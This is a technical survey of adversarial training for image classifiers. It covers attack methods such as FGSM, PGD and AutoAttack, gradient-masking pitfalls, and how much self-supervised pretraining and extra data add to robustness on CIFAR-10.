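# Combining adversarial training with pretraining and test-time transformations: how much robustness each adds

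## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make the classifier predict the wrong class, even though the picture looks the same to a person. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and trains the network to classify them correctly.

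Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks that bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero, but they still misclassify a large share of attacked images and lose some accuracy on unaltered ones. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the method by starting from a network pretrained on other data, training on more images, or changing the image just before classification. Judging these additions requires measuring robustness carefully, because many published defences seemed strong in early tests but failed against better attacks.

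### An adversarial example

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper altered a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by changing every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the neural network GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda and the altered copy as a gibbon.

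To find it, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. They then moved every value by the same amount ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

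This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and θ is the set of network weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained its success by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output shifts by 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by about 0.03. Random noise is therefore a poor approximation of an attack, and training on noisy images gives little protection.

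### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

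The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation δ that most increases the loss at the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a real network, so both are solved approximately.

In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each by at most 8.

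1. Draw a batch of training images and start each from a random point within the permitted range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has left the range. Do this seven times. A pixel with original value 100 that starts at 103 and keeps moving upward goes to 105, then 107, then stops at 108.
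3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, take its gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

The second item is projected gradient descent (PGD), named for the projection that pulls the image back after each step. Training uses the perturbed images for only one update, because the weights and the worst perturbation will have changed by the next pass.

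Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so the third item might not make progress on the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions and exact maxima, because the weight gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD solves the inner problem about as well as any gradient method can, but it doesn't prove that there are no worse perturbations elsewhere in the allowed range.

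Inner attacks that take less compute can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Training with a multi-step attack typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered test images, which for their wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

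### TRADES

The min-max objective gives no direct control over how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the unaltered image wrong, or it may get it right while the image lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change carries it across. The robust error is the sum of the two. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

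$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large when the network's output on that image differs from its output on the worst perturbed version. Implementations usually compute this difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the loss in that form, with a weight β in place of 1/λ.

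Training proceeds much as before, except that the inner attack must start from a small random perturbation of the image. At the unaltered image, the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the second term is zero, so the attack could not get started.

The weight 1/λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.7% under a 20-step PGD attack at 1/λ = 1. At 1/λ = 5, the figures were 81.7% and 50.6%. Changing the weight alone thus raised robustness by about six points and lowered ordinary accuracy by a little over five. Any claimed improvement that also lowers accuracy on unaltered images has to achieve a better tradeoff than this.

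### Accuracy and the size of the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only if it is reported with the attack used and the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make.

The budget depends on how one measures a change δ:

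- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, lets the attacker change every value by up to about 0.031.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, ordinary Euclidean distance.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

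These budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, which exceeds the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing one pixel value by 0.5 stays within that ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robustness in one norm gives only limited robustness in another, and robust accuracies at different budgets are not comparable.

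Robust accuracy measured with any real attack is an upper bound on the true value. Each successful perturbation proves that the model fails on that image, but a stronger attack might also fool it on the images that remain. As the attacks got stronger, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### AutoAttack

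PGD's settings have to be chosen by hand, and a poor choice makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically and leaves only the number of steps to choose. APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

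They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the probability the network assigns to the correct class rounds to 1. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first. Its probability is about 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no predictions, but the probability becomes 1 to machine precision and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the first and third scores. For a correctly classified image, the loss is minus that ratio, here −2/5, and the multiplication doesn't change it.

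AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, by repeatedly approximating the boundary between two classes as flat. It succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
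- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 defence in the 2020 tests, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy, Square Attack 48.0%, targeted APGD 41.2% and FAB 40.7%. Together they left 40.2%, less than any attack alone, because they succeeded on different images.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published papers. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Accuracy fell comparatively little for adversarially trained models. For example, the main TRADES model for CIFAR-10 dropped from a reported 56.4% to 53.1%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and it is best treated as one.

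### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. PGD, APGD and FAB are white-box attacks. A score-based attack, such as Square Attack, uses only the scores the network returns for chosen inputs. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted class.

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another. It often works, because different networks tend to share mistakes, but its strength depends heavily on the source. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD from three sources:

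| Model on which the attack was computed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A second copy, trained the same way from a different start | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

An evaluator who had only the second copy's perturbations would have credited the network with 14 points of robustness that it does not have.

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of every part of it. It may use any of the techniques above. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no automatic procedure can replace designing such an attack, because each defence fails in its own way. AutoAttack is a fair test of an ordinary fixed network, but its results can be misleading when the defence randomises its input or runs an optimisation at test time.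 Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes such defences for this reason. Evaluators normally run the standard attacks first and finish with an adaptive one.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most problems with test-time defences come from their effect on gradients. If a defence makes the gradient useless, PGD fails and robust accuracy looks high, even though just as many adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found it in seven of nine defences from one conference. They distinguished shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable; stochastic gradients, which vary with random choices at test time; and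 gradients that vanish or explode in a very long computation.

Their remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to compute the output, but replaces the step that breaks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to the nearest 0.1, with a loss equal to the square of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.64 rounds to 0.6, for a loss of 0.36. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the pixel. With BPDA, the attacker treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged. The gradient at 0.6 is then 1.2, so PGD increases the pixel value. Two steps of 0.01 bring it to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, and the loss rises to 0.49.

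Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), shows the same thing at full scale. The paper that introduced it reported about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with BPDA.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws and following the average. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Suppose a defence applies one of two transformations with equal probability, and the gradient for some pixel is +3 under the first and −1 under the second. The expected gradient is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. PGD with one draw per step uses only the sign, so it raises the pixel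 half the time, lowers it half the time, and makes no net progress on average. With ten draws per step, the average has the right sign about 95% of the time. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The defence's original evaluation had used only a single gradient step.

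When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long computation, or use BPDA to skip it.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masked gradients. One is that one-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Another is that attacks without gradients, or random sampling, find adversarial examples that white-box attacks miss. Accuracy may also stop falling as the perturbation budget grows, or stay above zero even when perturbations are unlimited. A defence may show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

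### Where additions enter, and what counts as a gain

Other methods can be added to adversarial training at three points. The first is the starting weights, which may be random or come from a network already trained on something else; the published TRADES algorithm works with either. The second is the training data. Unlabelled images can be used directly in the TRADES stability term, which needs no labels, and in the ordinary loss if a trained model labels them first. The third is the input at test time. The developer keeps the trained classifier f fixed and computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x), where g might flip, crop, blur or clean the image.

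The gain from an addition is a model's robust accuracy with it minus its robust accuracy without it, in percentage points. Both accuracies are measured at the same budget, each under the strongest attack available against that version of the model. The two versions share an architecture and adversarial training method if the addition changes the weights or the data, and they use the identical classifier, called the underlying model, if the addition is made at test time.

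The attack used to test the underlying model will often differ from the one used to test the complete defence. Suppose the model has 50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 60% with a cleaning step added, but an adaptive attack on the complete defence reduces accuracy to 48%. The gain is −2 points. The apparent 10-point gain arose because AutoAttack could not get through the cleaning step.

Even a carefully measured gain in robustness is an estimate. Both accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracies, so the difference between them can be higher or lower than the true gain. It is too high if the attack on the model with the added defence falls further short of the best possible attack than the attack on the model without it. Complicated defences are harder to attack well than plain networks, so the error will usually overstate the gain.

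## Pretraining with self-supervision before adversarial training

Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, but self-supervised pretraining offers a better starting point without needing labels. The developer first trains the network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as working out which way up a picture is, then drops the layers specific to that task and trains the rest on classification. Researchers had reason to expect this to improve robustness, because adversarial training seems to need many more examples than ordinary training, and unlabelled images are easy to collect.

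In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the idea systematically on CIFAR-10 and found that pretraining raised robust accuracy by three to four points. Later work suggests that part of this gain came from a weak baseline.

### Tasks, pretraining and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used three self-supervised tasks:

- Rotation turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle.
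- Jigsaw cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, and the network identifies the permutation.
- Selfie hides some patches, and the network picks the patch that belongs in a given gap.

All three tasks are classification problems with an ordinary loss, so PGD can attack them. Standard pretraining uses unaltered images. In adversarial pretraining, an attack changes the pixels within the budget to make the network fail at the self-supervised task, for example by predicting the wrong angle, and the network trains on the altered images.

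The developer then chooses how to fine-tune. Partial fine-tuning freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the later ones, while full fine-tuning updates every layer. Either can use ordinary or adversarial training. Three starting points (no pretraining, standard pretraining and adversarial pretraining) and four kinds of fine-tuning make twelve combinations, and Chen and colleagues reported eight of them.

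Their network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and the pretrained weights filled the first three of its blocks. They used the CIFAR-10 training images for both stages, so any gain came from the extra task and not from extra pictures. Training used ten-step PGD and testing used twenty-step PGD, both in the ℓ∞ norm. The paper prints the budget as 8/225, almost certainly a misprint for 8/255. Robust accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

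| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| None | Full, adversarial | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| Standard | Full, standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard | Full, adversarial | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Adversarial | Partial, standard | 6.30 | 18.22 | 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 37.65 | 45.10 | 32.59 |
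| Adversarial | Full, standard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. It raised the robust accuracy of a randomly initialized network from 0% to 47.22%, and the best pretraining task, Selfie, added 3.83 points. Selfie also raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points, to 86.02%. Ordinary full fine-tuning removed whatever robustness adversarial pretraining had produced.

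Adversarial pretraining did no better than standard pretraining when full adversarial fine-tuning followed. Robust accuracy averaged over the three tasks was 50.35% after adversarial pretraining and 50.77% after standard pretraining. This gap is probably noise, since Chen and colleagues report two different figures for the same Jigsaw configuration, 49.61% and 48.83%. They also tried adding random noise to the pretraining images instead of adversarial perturbations, and got between 50.2% and 51.3%.

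Pretraining also shortened fine-tuning. The network with random starting weights needed 99 epochs (passes through the training images), while the adversarially pretrained ones needed 46 to 50. Fine-tuning was at least as short after standard pretraining with Rotation (45 epochs) and Jigsaw (46), although Chen and colleagues credit adversarial pretraining with much of the reduction. Only Selfie fine-tuned faster after adversarial pretraining, in 50 epochs instead of 60. These counts exclude pretraining, so total training is shorter only for someone who already has the pretrained weights.

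When Chen and colleagues enlarged the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning rose slightly, from 49.64% to 50.61%.

### The ensemble and its AutoAttack result

The highest figure in the paper, 54.64%, comes from averaging the predictions of three networks, each pretrained on a different task. Chen and colleagues had noticed that the networks fail on different perturbed images. Perturbations computed on the Selfie network caused it to misclassify 49% of test images, but caused each of the other two to misclassify only 39%. The average beat the Selfie network by 3.59 points and the baseline by 7.42.

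That comparison is between an ensemble of three networks and a single network. Averaging three adversarially trained networks with different random starting weights might also help, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using different pretraining tasks. The ensemble also triples the computation needed for each prediction.

A version that needs less compute pretrained a single network on all three tasks at once, with an extra term that pushed the tasks' input gradients towards orthogonality. It reached 52.22% robust accuracy, 1.17 points above Selfie alone, but clean accuracy fell by 3.02 points. Adjusting the TRADES weight gains more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

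*RobustBench* (2020) reports the AutoAttack result for the ensemble. It lists a model from Chen and colleagues with 86.04% clean accuracy, the same as the three-network ensemble, and 51.56% robust accuracy, which is 3.08 points below the PGD figure. This drop is unremarkable, since Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by about 2.5 to 5 points. Neither paper reports an AutoAttack figure for the baseline. If the baseline also lost around three points, the 7.42-point gain would barely change.

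A bigger concern is that the baseline may have been weak. *RobustBench* also lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues, with no self-supervised pretraining, at 87.03% clean accuracy and 49.25% under AutoAttack. The three-network ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2.3 points higher, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. The two groups used different training recipes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that better ordinary adversarial training could have closed much of the gap.

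One possible explanation is robust overfitting. In long adversarial training runs, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines while clean accuracy keeps improving. Chen and colleagues state that they selected networks by clean accuracy. The baseline they selected had trained for 99 epochs and the pretrained networks for about half as long, so the baseline may have been well past its peak robust accuracy.

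A follow-up experiment suggests the same thing. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, selected networks by robust accuracy on held-out images. Selfie pretraining raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.36% to 49.83%, a gain of 0.47 points, compared with 3.83 in the earlier paper. The follow-up also used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and fine-tuned it with TRADES, so the selection rule may not account for all of the difference.

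### Adversarial contrastive learning

Jiang and colleagues mainly proposed replacing puzzles like Selfie with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. An adversarial perturbation works by changing the features a lot with a small change in the pixels. A contrastive loss directly penalises this large change in features, while training the network to predict a rotation angle does not.

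Their starting point was SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. For each image in a batch, SimCLR makes two views by random cropping and colour distortion. The encoder, which is the part of the network kept after pretraining, turns each view into features, and a small extra network maps those features to a vector z. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

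Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. SimCLR averages this loss over all the views.

In a batch of two images with two views each, suppose τ is 0.5 and one view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each view of the other image. Its loss is about 0.34. If an attacker changes the pixels so that the similarity to the partner drops to 0.3 and the similarity to one of the other image's views rises to 0.5, the loss rises to about 1.15. The attacker needs to know which views came from the same image, but doesn't need any labels.

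Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) puts that attack inside the pretraining loop. The version that worked best, called dual stream, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of unlabelled images and make two augmented views of each.
2. Run five steps of PGD on the pixels of both views to raise the contrastive loss, keeping the perturbations δ within the budget.
3. Compute the contrastive loss once on the unperturbed views and once on the perturbed views, and add the two.
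4. Update the weights to lower the total.

In symbols, with x̃ for an augmented view, the total is

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j;\, \theta, \theta_{\mathrm{bn}}) + \alpha\, \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}(\tilde{x}_i + \delta_i,\, \tilde{x}_j + \delta_j;\, \theta, \theta_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

where ℓ_NT is the averaged contrastive loss and α is 1 by default. Both terms share the weights θ but use different batch-normalisation parameters, θ_bn and θ_adv. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's features using their typical mean and spread, and these differ between clean and perturbed images. The separation matters a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues used one shared set of parameters, robust accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 52.82% to 40.10%.

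They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, then fine-tuned every layer with TRADES for 25 epochs. Under PGD at the same nominal budget as in the earlier paper, the results were:

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| Selfie, adversarial | 80.05 | 49.83 |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68 | 50.12 |
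| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

The paper's headline gain of 2.99 points is measured against Selfie. Compared with no pretraining, the gain is 3.46 points, or 5.26 on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Attacking the images during pretraining helped, since dual stream beat plain SimCLR by 2.85 points. Chen and colleagues had found no such benefit with their three tasks.

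The gain was smaller on a bigger network. A wide 34-layer ResNet reached 55.46% robust accuracy with TRADES alone and 56.72% when TRADES started from ACL weights, a difference of 1.26 points. Jiang and colleagues tested only with PGD, and AutoAttack usually lowers a single network's accuracy by more than 1.26 points below its PGD result. The difference could remain under AutoAttack, because both networks would lose accuracy, but a gain of about one point under PGD is weak evidence.

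Fine-tuning from ACL weights reached 47.38% robust accuracy on held-out images after one epoch. A randomly initialized network needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. But ACL pretraining took 1,000 epochs, each with its own inner attack, so the total compute is much higher unless several tasks share the same encoder.

Pretraining helped far more when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept all the CIFAR-10 training images but only 1% of the labels, and used a network trained on that 1% to label the rest. Robust accuracy was 30.46% without pretraining, 37.75% with Selfie, and 50.67% with ACL. Most of the difference came from the generated labels, of which 86.73% were correct with ACL and 37.67% without pretraining. With 10% of the labels, ACL's advantage over no pretraining shrank to 0.66 points.

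*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reviews several related methods that follow the same approach. RoCL also creates its perturbations by maximising a contrastive loss. DeACL first pretrains an encoder on unaltered images, then uses adversarial training to distil it into a robust one. DynACL changes the data augmentation during training. Its developers attributed the gap between self-supervised and supervised adversarial training to augmentation, and reported results comparable to supervised training after making this change.

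### Frozen encoders and full fine-tuning

Robustness figures for these methods depend heavily on how much of the network the developer retrains. RobustSSL, a public benchmark for robust self-supervised pretraining, therefore ranks models separately in three settings. Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains only a final linear layer on unaltered images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning trains the same layer on perturbed images, and adversarial full fine-tuning trains the whole network on them. The benchmark tests models with AutoAttack in all three.

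In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy under PGD differed widely between these settings. With the ACL encoder frozen and its batch-normalisation parameters for perturbed images in use, an ordinarily trained final layer gave 30.31% and an adversarially trained one gave 44.22%. Full adversarial fine-tuning gave 52.82%. The frozen results measure how much robustness pretraining gave the features. The full fine-tuning result is more relevant to someone who wants the most robust classifier and can retrain the whole network.

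The frozen encoder's robustness also depended on its batch-normalisation parameters. Jiang and colleagues kept the same convolutional weights, switched to the parameters for unperturbed images, and trained a new final layer. Clean accuracy rose to 91.02% and robust accuracy fell to 0.20%. Training that layer adversarially raised robust accuracy only to 0.28%. A developer who loads the parameters for unperturbed images by mistake would get an accurate classifier with essentially no robustness.

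### Self-supervision as an auxiliary loss

The self-supervised task can also run alongside adversarial training instead of before it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues proposed this in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Their network has two outputs, one for the image's class and one for its rotation, and training minimises both losses together.

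Chen and colleagues compared this with their own Rotation pretraining, and neither approach was clearly ahead. Pretraining gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy but 0.74 points less robust accuracy under PGD. It did better against all twelve other attacks, none of them used in training, by 1.03 to 6.53 points.

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, found that the details of the auxiliary loss decide whether it helps. They trained on the usual perturbed images and on a rotated copy of each batch, with the combined loss

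$$L_{\mathrm{class}}(x + \delta,\, y) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{rot}}(x_{\mathrm{rot}},\, r)$$

where r is the rotation angle and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary task. They then varied the treatment of the rotated copies. The copies could stay unperturbed, as in the formula, or they could be perturbed too, with an attack based either on the classification loss alone or on both losses. For a ResNet-18 trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twenty-step PGD left these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

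| Training | Clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.46 | 66.98 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| Rotated copies unperturbed | 86.59 | 68.71 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| Rotated copies perturbed, attack on classification loss | 86.24 | 68.96 | 45.77 | 35.54 |
| Rotated copies perturbed, attack on both losses | 84.61 | 68.61 | 48.11 | 38.76 |

With unperturbed copies, the auxiliary task raised accuracy against small attacks but slightly lowered it at and above the training budget. The drop was much clearer in the ℓ2 norm. For networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the auxiliary task raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.68% at a budget of 0.1, but lowered it from 64.46% to 62.17% at 0.5 and from 34.05% to 28.80% at 1.0. Increasing λ lowered accuracy further at large budgets. Testing at a single small budget would have shown only the improvement.

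A plausible reason is that the rotation term rewards good performance on unperturbed images, much as the first term of TRADES does, which moves the network along the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Attacking both losses removes that imbalance. It raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 3.42 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.85 points, a much better tradeoff than adjusting the TRADES weight gives. Kucer and colleagues compare it to ensemble adversarial training because the network has to resist attacks on several objectives at once. Jigsaw worked nearly as well as Rotation, with 47.57% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so the benefit here is not specific to predicting rotations.

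Adversarial Rotation pretraining in the ℓ2 norm, followed by ordinary adversarial training, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.01% to 45.91%. The same pretraining in the ℓ∞ norm gave 43.70%. When the later training included the auxiliary loss with both attacks, pretrained networks reached 47.37% and 47.16%, slightly less than the 48.11% reached from random starting weights. A developer who already uses the auxiliary loss therefore has little reason to pretrain on the same task. All of these figures come from PGD attacks on small networks, using one dataset.

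### Standard self-supervised encoders on their own

Most self-supervised encoders available for download had no adversarial training. Çağatan and colleagues compared seven of them with a supervised network, all ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. They concluded that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust for image classification, though the advantage narrows considerably after fine-tuning.

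Most of the attacks were much weaker than the ones described so far. The ImageNet score averages over many kinds of attack, including universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. For FGSM and PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, the paper lists budgets of 0.25 and 1 without a unit. The accuracies under attack make sense only if these budgets are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which would make the larger one 1/255. The table below gives accuracy under attack, in percent. The CIFAR-10 columns use one-step FGSM at the smaller budget, and all fine-tuning was non-adversarial.

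| Encoder | ImageNet, average over attacks | CIFAR-10, frozen encoder | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34.5 | 42.8 | 62.3 |
| MoCoV3 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 72.0 |
| BYOL | 38.9 | 31.0 | 67.0 |
| VICReg | 37.0 | 33.0 | 68.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 36.5 | 33.0 | 66.9 |
| DINO | 34.2 | 27.6 | 77.8 |
| SwAV | 32.6 | 19.4 | 79.9 |
| SimCLR | 32.1 | 37.9 | 67.3 |

These numbers support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. Four of the seven self-supervised encoders beat the supervised network on ImageNet, and three did slightly worse. With a frozen encoder on CIFAR-10, the supervised network did best under this attack. SwAV ranked last with a frozen encoder but first after fine-tuning.

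Çağatan and colleagues also measured how well an encoder's drop in accuracy on ImageNet predicted its drop on other datasets. For attacks tailored to each image, the correlation was 0.88 with frozen encoders but only 0.36 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations it stayed at 0.93 after fine-tuning, so the choice of encoder may matter more against an attacker who must reuse a single perturbation.

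None of this makes a network robust at the perturbation budgets used to test adversarially trained networks. *RobustBench* lists 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a standard supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues' networks with standard self-supervised pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning also had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all three pretraining tasks.

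## Adding unlabelled or generated images to adversarial training

Most of the self-supervised pretraining experiments on CIFAR-10 reused the dataset's 50,000 training images. Adversarial training can also use extra images, either unlabelled ones from the web or ones from a generative model that imitates the dataset. Extra images have given larger gains on CIFAR-10 than self-supervised pretraining has, probably because a robust classifier needs many more examples than an ordinary one.

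### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that an adversarially trained network could classify attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. It was about 87% accurate on unaltered test images, so the overfitting mostly affected its robustness.

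They then analysed a much simpler problem. Each example has d numerical features and belongs to class +1 or −1. The average of class +1 is a fixed vector θ* of length √d, and the average of class −1 is −θ*. An example is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every feature:

$$y \in \{-1, +1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. If σ is at most a constant times d^{1/4}, a single training example gives 99% accuracy. To get 99% accuracy against an attacker who can change every feature by ε, the same learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples when ε isn't very small and is at most 1/4.

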